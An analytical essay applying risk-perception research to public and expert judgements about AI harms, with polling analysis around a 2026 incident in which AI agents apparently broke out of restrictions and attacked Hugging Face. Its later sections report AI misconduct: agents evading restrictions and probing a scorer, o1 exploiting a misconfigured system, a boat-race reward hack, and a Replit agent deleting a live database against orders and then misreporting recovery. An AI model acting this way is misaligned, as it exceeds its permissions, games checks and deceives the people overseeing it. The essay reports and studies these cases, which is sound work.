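People judge risks by their character as well as by how often they occur. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* lists all nine, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. Ratings on several of these characteristics rose and fell together, and researchers have repeatedly found three underlying factors, which they call dread risk, unknown risk and the number of people exposed.

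Slovic brought this work together in *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread was the most important factor in how the public judged risk. The more a hazard frightened people and seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

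Unfamiliarity makes a single accident matter more. Slovic argued that a train crash may kill many people but cause little social disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system can have much larger effects, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) also asked why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and heavy economic losses, and they looked for the answer in how hazards interact with psychological and social processes.

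Some of this is reasonable. We can learn more from an accident in a poorly understood system than from another train crash, as Alexander allowed when he made an exception for events that expose a flaw in somebody's model. People also often dread severe harms more, and a severe harm may deserve a lower threshold. But it is a mistake to conclude that a harm is more *likely* because it is more frightening. If people in a survey rate only how "risky" AI is, we can't tell whether their answers reflect this mistake or a sensible concern about severity.

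Loss of control over AI systems would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and biased hiring software would score lower. If so, an escaped agent should lower people's thresholds more than a discriminatory hiring program that did the same amount of damage. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) uses the rating method to compare how the public and academic AI experts see AI, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it to survey the public, and *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars* applies Slovic's approach to self-driving vehicles. Such ratings can show which uses of AI people find risky, but researchers would need ratings from before and after an incident to show that dread makes a threshold fall further.

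*Perception Gaps* also describes a regular finding from other technologies that people tend to think useful things are safe and risky things are not much use. Somebody who relies on an AI assistant every day may therefore be slow to see agents as dangerous. A frightening incident could also make AI seem less useful, even if its usefulness hasn't changed.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

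Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* what determines whether people protect themselves against rare, severe losses. Flood insurance provides useful evidence because buying it costs money and leaves a record.

In a 2014 study of flood insurance across the United States, the economist Justin Gallagher compared how many policies people held before and after large regional floods. In flooded communities, the number rose by about 9% in the year after the flood, then fell steadily until the effect disappeared after about nine years. The number rose about a third as much in communities that stayed dry but received the same television stations.

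One flood adds little to a record that covers decades, so residents who knew the whole record should hardly have reacted. Gallagher found that their behaviour fitted a model in which people update by Bayes' rule but forget older floods or never learned of them. The rise in insurance was only 9% of the policies already held, so the great majority of households did not change what they did. Sales figures also can't show whether the new buyers thought another flood was more likely or had become less willing to run the same risk.

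The closest comparison for AI is a series of surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA). On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

| AAA survey | Americans afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
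| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |

Fear rose by ten points after the crash and had fallen by only two a year later, a drop small enough to be chance. This evidence concerns an actual AI harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of availability. A Tesla driver also died that March while using the car's driver-assistance system. Many respondents had never seen any evidence about how safe these cars were, so a first death could reasonably have changed their minds. Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017 with no comparable event to explain it, so a ten-point change can happen for other reasons.

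If concern about AI agents behaves like demand for flood insurance, the alarm of July 2026 will fade unless new incidents renew it. It would fade even if the agents became more capable, because forgetting depends on the time since the last incident rather than the current danger. It is hard to tell from the AAA figures how quickly that would happen.

### Rare events that people have not met

The availability heuristic suggests that people overrate dangers they can easily recall. People who learn only from their own experience often make the opposite error. In 2004 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students a set of choices between gambles. In one, they could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read these odds. The other half clicked two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome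 per click, before making a single choice that counted.

Among the students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by clicking. The rest took the gamble. In the clicking group, the typical student clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. In seven draws, the chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability is 0.9^7, or about 48%. So many of these students probably chose the gamble without ever having seen the large loss, and they may have reasoned well from the few outcomes they saw.

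Each person's everyday use of AI gives them only a small sample of what can go wrong. Someone who has had 300 conversations with a chatbot without harm can be fairly sure that serious harm occurs less than once in a hundred conversations, because at that rate the chance of 300 harmless conversations would be only about 5%. But their experience is almost no evidence about a harm that occurs once in a million conversations. If people hold a billion conversations, that harm will happen about a thousand times, yet nearly every user will have had no harmful conversations and will sincerely believe the danger is farfetched.

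Hertwig and colleagues studied gambles, so this is only a prediction about AI, but it fits the flood data fairly well. People who have never experienced a rare event give it too little weight, and people who have just experienced it may give it too much, so a judgement can jump from one error to the other when the event occurs. The official who called attacks by AI agents farfetched in June may have been giving them too little weight, in which case part of the change in August was a correction.

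### When a near miss reassures

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations make decisions, found that people often learn the wrong lesson from a near miss, even though it could alert them to a danger without anyone getting hurt.

In one of their experiments, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and much better than the one whose mission failed.

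In another experiment, people controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. All of them knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to past escapes making the same odds feel less risky. In the terms used here, θ had risen, so people needed a larger danger before they would stop.

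Past escapes are some evidence of safety, so ignoring them entirely would also be a mistake. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would get through three storms only about 22% of the time, so someone who knew of three safe crossings might reasonably lower their estimate of *p*, the chance of failure. To do that, they need a count of the crossings and some reason to think the next storm will be like the earlier ones.

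Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) showed that people can see the same near miss as a sign of safety or as a narrow escape, depending on how it is described. When people read about a storm that had left a house unharmed, they became less inclined to insure against the next one. This effect largely disappeared when the account also made clear how close the damage had come.

Reports about AI can be read both ways. When an OpenAI agent failed to break through a file restriction in May 2026, somebody could have concluded that the restriction worked, or that agents had begun attacking restrictions. The first conclusion would soon have looked wrong, because other agents reached the internet within three weeks. The attack on Hugging Face did harm, but it was also a near miss for something worse. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day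 earlier encourages the first reading, and Cotra's comparison with an AI takeover encourages the second. Going by Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, readers of the two accounts will set different thresholds even if they agree on every fact. Pollsters could check this by describing the same escape one way to a random half of a sample and the other way to the rest.

### When examples become rare or common

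People can change what they count as an example of a harm, as well as how likely they think it is. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

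The effect was hard to remove. It still appeared when students knew that blue dots would become less common, and when the change came suddenly. Levari and colleagues told some students to answer consistently, and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect. Adding the bonus made it about 30% smaller on the researchers' statistical measure, but it was still clearly present.

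The effect also extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In the last study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. For some of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began rejecting borderline proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

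The reversed version of the experiment is the most relevant to AI in 2026. Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the total, and students became *less* likely to call a borderline dot blue. If AI incidents are becoming more common, people may likewise stop counting the milder ones. An agent that reads a file it shouldn't would have made the news in 2024, but after the break-ins of 2026 it may look like an ordinary software fault. Under the availability heuristic, the same run of incidents should make people think serious harm is more likely. People could therefore become more afraid of break-ins and less interested in the small violations that come before them.

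If better safeguards made break-ins rare, reviewers might start classifying trivial faults as escapes and conclude that nothing had improved. Levari and colleagues suggest that people similarly miss progress on social problems because their definition of the problem has widened.

At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has failed. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated a study in which women judged whether computer-generated bodies were overweight while thin bodies became more common. The original study found the effect with 419 participants, but the replication, with 201, did not. Clearer Thinking attributes this mainly to a design that showed very few bodies in the ambiguous range, where a shift would be visible, and doesn't regard its result as strong evidence against the idea.

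A more important limit comes from research on searching for rare things. Airport screeners and radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare, which is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the difference to feedback. Participants judged whether dots were blue, both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right, and in both conditions the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Once blue dots became rare, participants called fewer borderline dots blue with feedback and more of them blue without it. Their criterion, the signal detection term for how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue, moved, while their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

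Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. They suggest that people with feedback become stricter because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback condition first showed no widening afterwards. In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and did not shift without it. Feedback clearly matters, but the widening may not appear in every task or in every kind of expert.

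People get feedback on some judgements about AI harms much sooner than on others. Someone who says that loss of control is a near-term harm on a twenty-year horizon may wait twenty years to find out. A security team that reviews alerts about AI agents can often settle a case the same day, and most alerts may turn out to be harmless. If the laboratory results carry over, then when serious cases are rare, the public will count more events as dangerous, while the security team will count fewer and miss more real attacks. The laboratory studies used dots and shapes, so they can't establish this, but a company could test it by planting known attacks among its alerts and measuring how many its reviewers catch as real ones become rarer. Lyu and colleagues suggest something similar for medical scans, where planted cases would also provide feedback, though they note that nobody knows how well occasional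 feedback works.

### Getting used to deviations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower change in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas away from the joints. Starting with the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers sometimes found that gas had damaged the seals, which the design had not allowed for. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the margin of safety was still large enough, and approved further flights. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and then to accept somewhat worse damage.

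Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, though people often use the phrase for workers who break rules and get away with it. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. Only someone who compared the last decision with the original design would have seen how far the standard had moved. This makes normalisation harder to notice than the reassurance from one near miss, because nobody ever decides to accept a much larger risk.

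Her evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, not an experiment. It shows how a threshold can drift, but not how often this happens. A historian who starts from a disaster will naturally notice the warnings that preceded it, and historians rarely write about the many organisations that correctly accept small anomalies for years.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack look broadly similar, because OpenAI staff saw early signs of agents evading their restrictions and let a test run continue. We could call this normalisation only if we knew that the staff had once treated such behaviour as serious and had relaxed because earlier cases had no serious consequences. They may simply have misjudged one alert. Records of how a company classified similar alerts over a year or two would help to tell these explanations apart.

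A harmless record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that each time an agent escapes its test, there is a 2% chance of serious damage. The chance of twenty harmless escapes in a row is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, so a company could easily see twenty and learn little about whether the risk was 2% or zero. The record is even weaker evidence when conditions change. Challenger took off in weather about 8°C colder than at any earlier launch, and the cold made its seals less effective. AI companies also change the conditions when they introduce a more capable model, which they do every few months.

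## How public judgement has moved

The research on memory gives conflicting predictions about the summer of 2026. If people judge a danger by how easily they recall examples, the break-ins by AI agents should have made them more worried, but if they judge it by whether they know a victim, they should hardly have reacted. Opinion polls can help settle this only where pollsters asked the same question in the same words before and after the break-ins. Many of the striking percentages in that autumn's news came from questions pollsters had not asked before.

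### What Americans expected within ten years

An older survey comes closest to measuring what the public counts as near-term. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents said how likely each one was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, choosing from probability ranges that ran from under 5% to over 95%. Their answers are estimates of *p*(*T*) with a horizon of ten years, so a reader can apply a threshold to them to see which harms the public would have called near-term.

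Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe rated AI-assisted surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and threats to data privacy as the most likely problems. They therefore took AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously eight years before the attack on Hugging Face, although they were presumably thinking of attacks that people would direct. Zhang and Dafoe also asked what would happen if machines could do most work better than people, and 12% expected an extremely bad result, possibly human extinction.

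Most later pollsters stopped specifying a time horizon and asked people how concerned they were. That question is easier to answer, but a rise in concern can't show whether *p* went up or θ came down. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can reasonably be very concerned, while someone certain that deepfakes will spread may be only mildly concerned.

### One question since 2023

The longest useful series of polls comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 and 1,989 adults in a one-day poll that November (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov (2025) reported that concern rose in the first half of 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked again about three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

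| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern about extinction from AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose by nine by the spring of 2026. Both changes came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so concern can change substantially without an incident of that kind. The first reading came amid intense publicity about AI, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Concern may have faded afterwards in the way that demand for flood insurance fades after a flood, but nobody designed the series to test that explanation, and many other things changed in those twenty months.

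Answers to a second repeated question changed in a similar way. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the following spring.

Not every worry about AI rose at the same time. In August 2024, 48% of American workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. That share fell to 31% by June 2025, even though fear of extinction was rising, then climbed back to 41% by spring 2026. If people had simply lowered their threshold for all AI harms, the two worries should have moved together.

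In the spring 2026 survey, 74% said that neither they nor anybody they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, yet 64% expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the United States. Most Americans were evidently not judging this harm by cases among people they knew, although people have been found to judge how common a cause of death is that way. They were also making a forecast, for which past cases are a limited guide.

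The series has two weaknesses. YouGov asked the question as the third of three in April 2023, but as the thirtieth of those it published in 2026, after a long list of other worries about AI. Its respondents also come from an opt-in panel, which anybody can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such panels out of its comparison of polls because they can mislead badly. It cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew Research Center got 3% using a randomly recruited panel. A steady bias from the panel would distort every reading in the table by about the same amount, so the changes are more trustworthy than the levels.

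Pew's own results point to a long rise in concern. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021. Roser notes that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently, beginning with a short definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew finished its 2026 interviews on 28 June, about two weeks before the attack.

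### Before and after the summer

Two polling organisations published results for the same question from before and after July 2026. In March, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% at the end of September and described it as little changed. If the September sample was about as large as the 1,397 people in March, these results would be hard to reconcile with a true rise of more than about three points. Fear of riding in self-driving cars rose by ten points after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, but the Quinnipiac measure showed no change that large after the agents' break-ins.

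The question may have been poorly suited to detecting the effect, because people can believe that escaped agents are dangerous to companies and governments without expecting harm in their own daily lives. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is more relevant, but there is no March figure to compare it with.

The other comparison, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, suggests a large change among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is very unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about ten points even if each survey had included only 300 liberals. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add roughly five points to the national figure.

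It is less clear when liberals changed their minds, because the comparison covers three years and Pew had already found a party gap in June, when 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September found a wider gap on a different question, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

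News of the break-ins was available to everybody, so if they had been the main cause, conservatives' views should have shifted too, unless conservatives heard less about the break-ins or trusted the reports less. Party politics explains the pattern more easily. President Trump backs fast development of AI, which gives his opponents a reason to distrust it and his supporters a reason not to worry.

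Democrats have also become more concerned about an unrelated harm, AI's effect on the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported that about two thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about it in a September Associated Press poll, up from about half in 2025. The incidents may have lowered people's thresholds generally, but Democrats may also have turned against the AI industry or watched data centres being built nearby. The last two explanations seem more likely, because the poll recorded the change among Democrats.

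On 10 September, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). This is close to asking whether the harm is farfetched, but the question gave no time frame, so respondents could have been thinking of next year or the next century. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the same month, and introduced the subject with that week's warnings about AI instead of the summer's break-ins.

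### Whether three points is a real rise

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points.

It is tempting to conclude that a three-point rise just reaches the margin. But that margin applies to a single poll. When two polls are compared, both contain sampling error, and the margin on the difference is larger:

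margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents. If the August poll was as large as September's, shares of 0.36 and 0.39 give a margin of about 3.8 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise.

The true margin is probably wider still. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that weighting gave its survey of 1,330 adults a design effect of 1.68, so the sample was only as informative as a simple random sample of about 790 people. If the Reuters/Ipsos polls had the same design effect, the margin on the change would be about 4.9 points, and the results would be compatible with anything from a fall of two points to a rise of eight.

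So the two polls cannot show whether opinion changed. For a three-point change to exceed the margin of error, each poll would need about 2,000 respondents, or about 3,400 with that design effect. By the same calculation, the six-point rise YouGov found between March and June 2025 barely exceeds its margin of roughly 5.7 points, and the two-point rise over the following nine months is well within its margin.

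Describing the September figure as the highest since March adds little. When readings vary by chance, one of them has to be the highest, and news reports highlight it when it is also the latest.

Even a real rise from August to September would be very unlikely to show the first effect of the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed their cases by the end of July, so the August figure should already include any immediate reaction.

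### Incidents, warnings or politics

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views by 9 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower AI development.

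Pollsters began surveying the public within days. Public First polled for Politico from 13 to 15 September, CBS News and YouGov polled from 16 to 18 September, and Reuters/Ipsos finished its poll on 20 September. All three polls came after both the break-ins and the warnings, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. Most Reuters/Ipsos respondents knew of the warnings, with 69% saying they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

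The warnings and many of the questions were about extinction. Someone who had never heard of Hugging Face could have become more worried after learning that an AI company's researchers thought its product might kill everyone. That may be reasonable, since those researchers know things that outsiders do not, but their statements are a different kind of evidence from an attack that happened. The incidents may also have affected opinion indirectly, by making company staff more willing to speak out and journalists more willing to listen.

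The polls found more concern about people misusing AI than about agents acting by themselves. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would misuse them. If the break-ins had dominated people's thinking, we might expect the reverse, but they may still have narrowed the gap. To find out, pollsters would have needed to ask the same questions in the spring.

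Fear of AI was also high before September. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll covered by Android Central found that most Americans said AI might one day destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely in late May and early June 2026. These polls asked different questions from September's, so the figures are not comparable, but they show that the public did not dismiss extinction before the agents escaped.

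The Chapman University survey of American fears can appear to show a change in opinion that nobody has measured. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that two AI fears, harm to the political process and harm to the economy, entered the survey's top ten for the first time in 2026. But the researchers had only just added specific questions about AI, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the results. Without those questions, the two fears could not have reached the top ten earlier. The interviews also took place in April, before the break-ins, so a reader who saw the ranking after July would be wrong to attribute it to them.

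People who use AI often were less afraid of it in that survey. Of those who used it at least weekly, 46% feared harm to the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. YouGov found something similar in June 2025, when weekly users expected AI to benefit society by 51% to 27%, although the public overall leaned the other way. Everyday use may reassure people, as the research on rare events and personal experience would predict, or people who already liked AI may have chosen to use it more. If use reassures people, its spread would have been reducing concern during the same months that the news was increasing it.

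### Why one poll finds 33% and another 73%

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two or three weeks later, in a poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. The polls asked different questions, and most of the gap comes from which answers each figure includes, not from a collapse in concern.

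The Quinnipiac figure adds the 38% who were "very" concerned to the 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. The Ipsos figure includes only people who called the risk high. If we count only the strongest answer in each poll, the gap shrinks from 40 points to five.

Other polls show the same effect of grouping answers.

| Poll | What people judged | Strongest answer only | Every answer that pollsters or newspapers counted |
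|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Their concern that AI will end the human race | 18% | 45% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% | 63% |

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks Politico's headline figure of 63% into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%. Both figures describe the same answers accurately, so a writer can make the public seem more or less alarmed by choosing between them.

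The wording also makes some questions easier to agree with. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A respondent only has to accept that a future system might pose a threat. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, which is a stronger claim. Roser concludes from the Quinnipiac result that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is fair, but the question doesn't measure how likely people think the risk is or when they expect it.

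The share of people recorded as concerned also depends on how many give no opinion. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were not sure, and leaving them out raises the share who were concerned from 45% to about 54%. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone in March, and if it did so again in September, respondents may have found it harder to decline than they would on a web form with a "not sure" button. Offering a middle option can also lower the share recorded as concerned. In Pew's June survey, 37% said they were as excited as they were concerned.

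Even the name of the danger may matter. In a separate survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% for AI alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also be due to availability, because "AI", unlike "a technology", brings a particular story to mind.

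Comparisons within a single poll avoid most of these problems, because the same people choose from the same answer options. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of hacking, 40 points more than saw a high risk of extinction. More people saw a high risk where the evidence was much stronger, which broadly fits a sensible reading of the July attack. If the public had simply panicked, it would have rated both risks high.

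### Whether the change lasted

Polls from November 2026 could show whether any rise in worry outlasted the news, but none appears to have repeated a question from September. On 16 November, Roser compared five high-quality American surveys, the most recent of which was the Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October. That poll was taken less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face and about five weeks after Coxon's resignation. An Associated Press poll published on 8 October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Unease was therefore widespread in early October, but one poll can't show whether it was rising or falling.

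Annenberg's 2026 surveys provide a good baseline. Annenberg asked a randomly recruited panel the same core questions about AI in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second wave, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published in August, ended two days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack. If Annenberg asks again, it can compare the change across the summer with the change during the spring, when no such incident had happened.

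Even then, the effects of the break-ins and the warnings would be hard to separate. Experiments could separate them, because researchers can decide what each person reads. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 common worries about AI randomly gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each worry and 203 people a longer description with examples, and asked everyone about their general concern before and after. Researchers could build on this design by adding one group that reads a plain account of the Hugging Face attack and another that reads Hubinger's warning. If they also asked for a probability within ten years, as Zhang and Dafoe did, they could see whether reading about the attack changed people's estimates or only how worried they felt.

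A survey taken before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 is another way to study the effect of argument without an incident, because the talk took place four months before the attack. But the audience had chosen to attend, and may respond to an argument about AI quite differently from people who would never have gone.

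## How expert judgement has moved

Researchers who survey experts ask how likely something is within a stated period more often than pollsters do, so they come closer to measuring *p*. Some experts have made public predictions about particular harms, and enough years have passed to compare a few of these with what happened.

### AI-assisted cyberattack

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. At the time, an attacker could send a crude fraudulent email to a million people or a carefully researched one to a few. The report predicted that using AI to automate such work "will alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks".

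Public evidence took slightly longer than five years to appear. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five groups linked to governments had used language models, mainly for research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI judged that the models had given them only limited help.

The first well-documented attacks in which AI did much of the work date from 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. In November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Outside security researchers complained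 that Anthropic had published no technical traces, so the estimate rests on the company's account alone.

Expert reports changed their wording to match. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, described state-backed attackers as exploring AI. The second edition, in February 2026, described criminals and state-linked groups as actively using it, and left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. In the OECD's terms, the hazard had led to incidents. This harm could be called near-term without lowering θ, because *p* had risen to a near certainty for attacks of moderate size. The cases provide much less evidence about the chance of an attack that brings down a power grid.

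### AI agents acting outside their instructions

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was carefully designed. He wrote that it "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself" because both would help it win at chess. He did not estimate when this might happen or how likely it was.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, explained why he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil by comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He has said that nobody can do useful work on overpopulation there because nobody has yet set foot on the planet. His objection was therefore partly about how far off the problem was and partly about whether early work would achieve anything.

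A year later, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to show that early work was possible. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), they set out research questions about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room. That December, OpenAI published a real case from a video game. OpenAI's program was supposed to win a boat race, but it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting targets, which earned more points than finishing.

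Like the boat, a more worrying case in September 2024 harmed nobody. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its o1 model when the machine the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to launch a new copy of the target, and read the answer from there.

The first well-documented case of actual harm came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. A year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

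The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 treats such failures as malfunctions, and warns that agents leave people less time to step in before something goes wrong. It treats loss of control in the strong sense, where people have no clear way to regain control, as a separate risk, and concludes that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it. The break-ins five months later clearly belong with the malfunctions. Cotra and her critics disagree about whether they also weaken the report's conclusion about loss of control.

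The agents of 2026 showed no sign of being evil, so nobody has refuted Ng on that point. But his comparison also suggested that there was nothing yet to work on, and within two years the boat program was misbehaving. Omohundro correctly predicted that machines would break into other machines, but not why. He expected them to seek copies of themselves and more resources, whereas investigators found that the July agents were looking for clues about how a scorer worked.

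### Election deepfakes

Experts were at least as worried about deepfakes. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed fake could tip an election. The same year, several researchers bet cocktails on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views by the end of the year, and the sceptics won. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade voters was "one of my areas of greatest concern".

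The first well-documented case came that September in Slovakia. Two days before a national election, a fabricated recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. His party lost by about five points, and many newspapers presented the recording as a possible cause. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in 2024 and found no good basis for that claim. Nobody had measured the recording's effect on votes, and it was one influence among many in a country where politicians often spread false stories.

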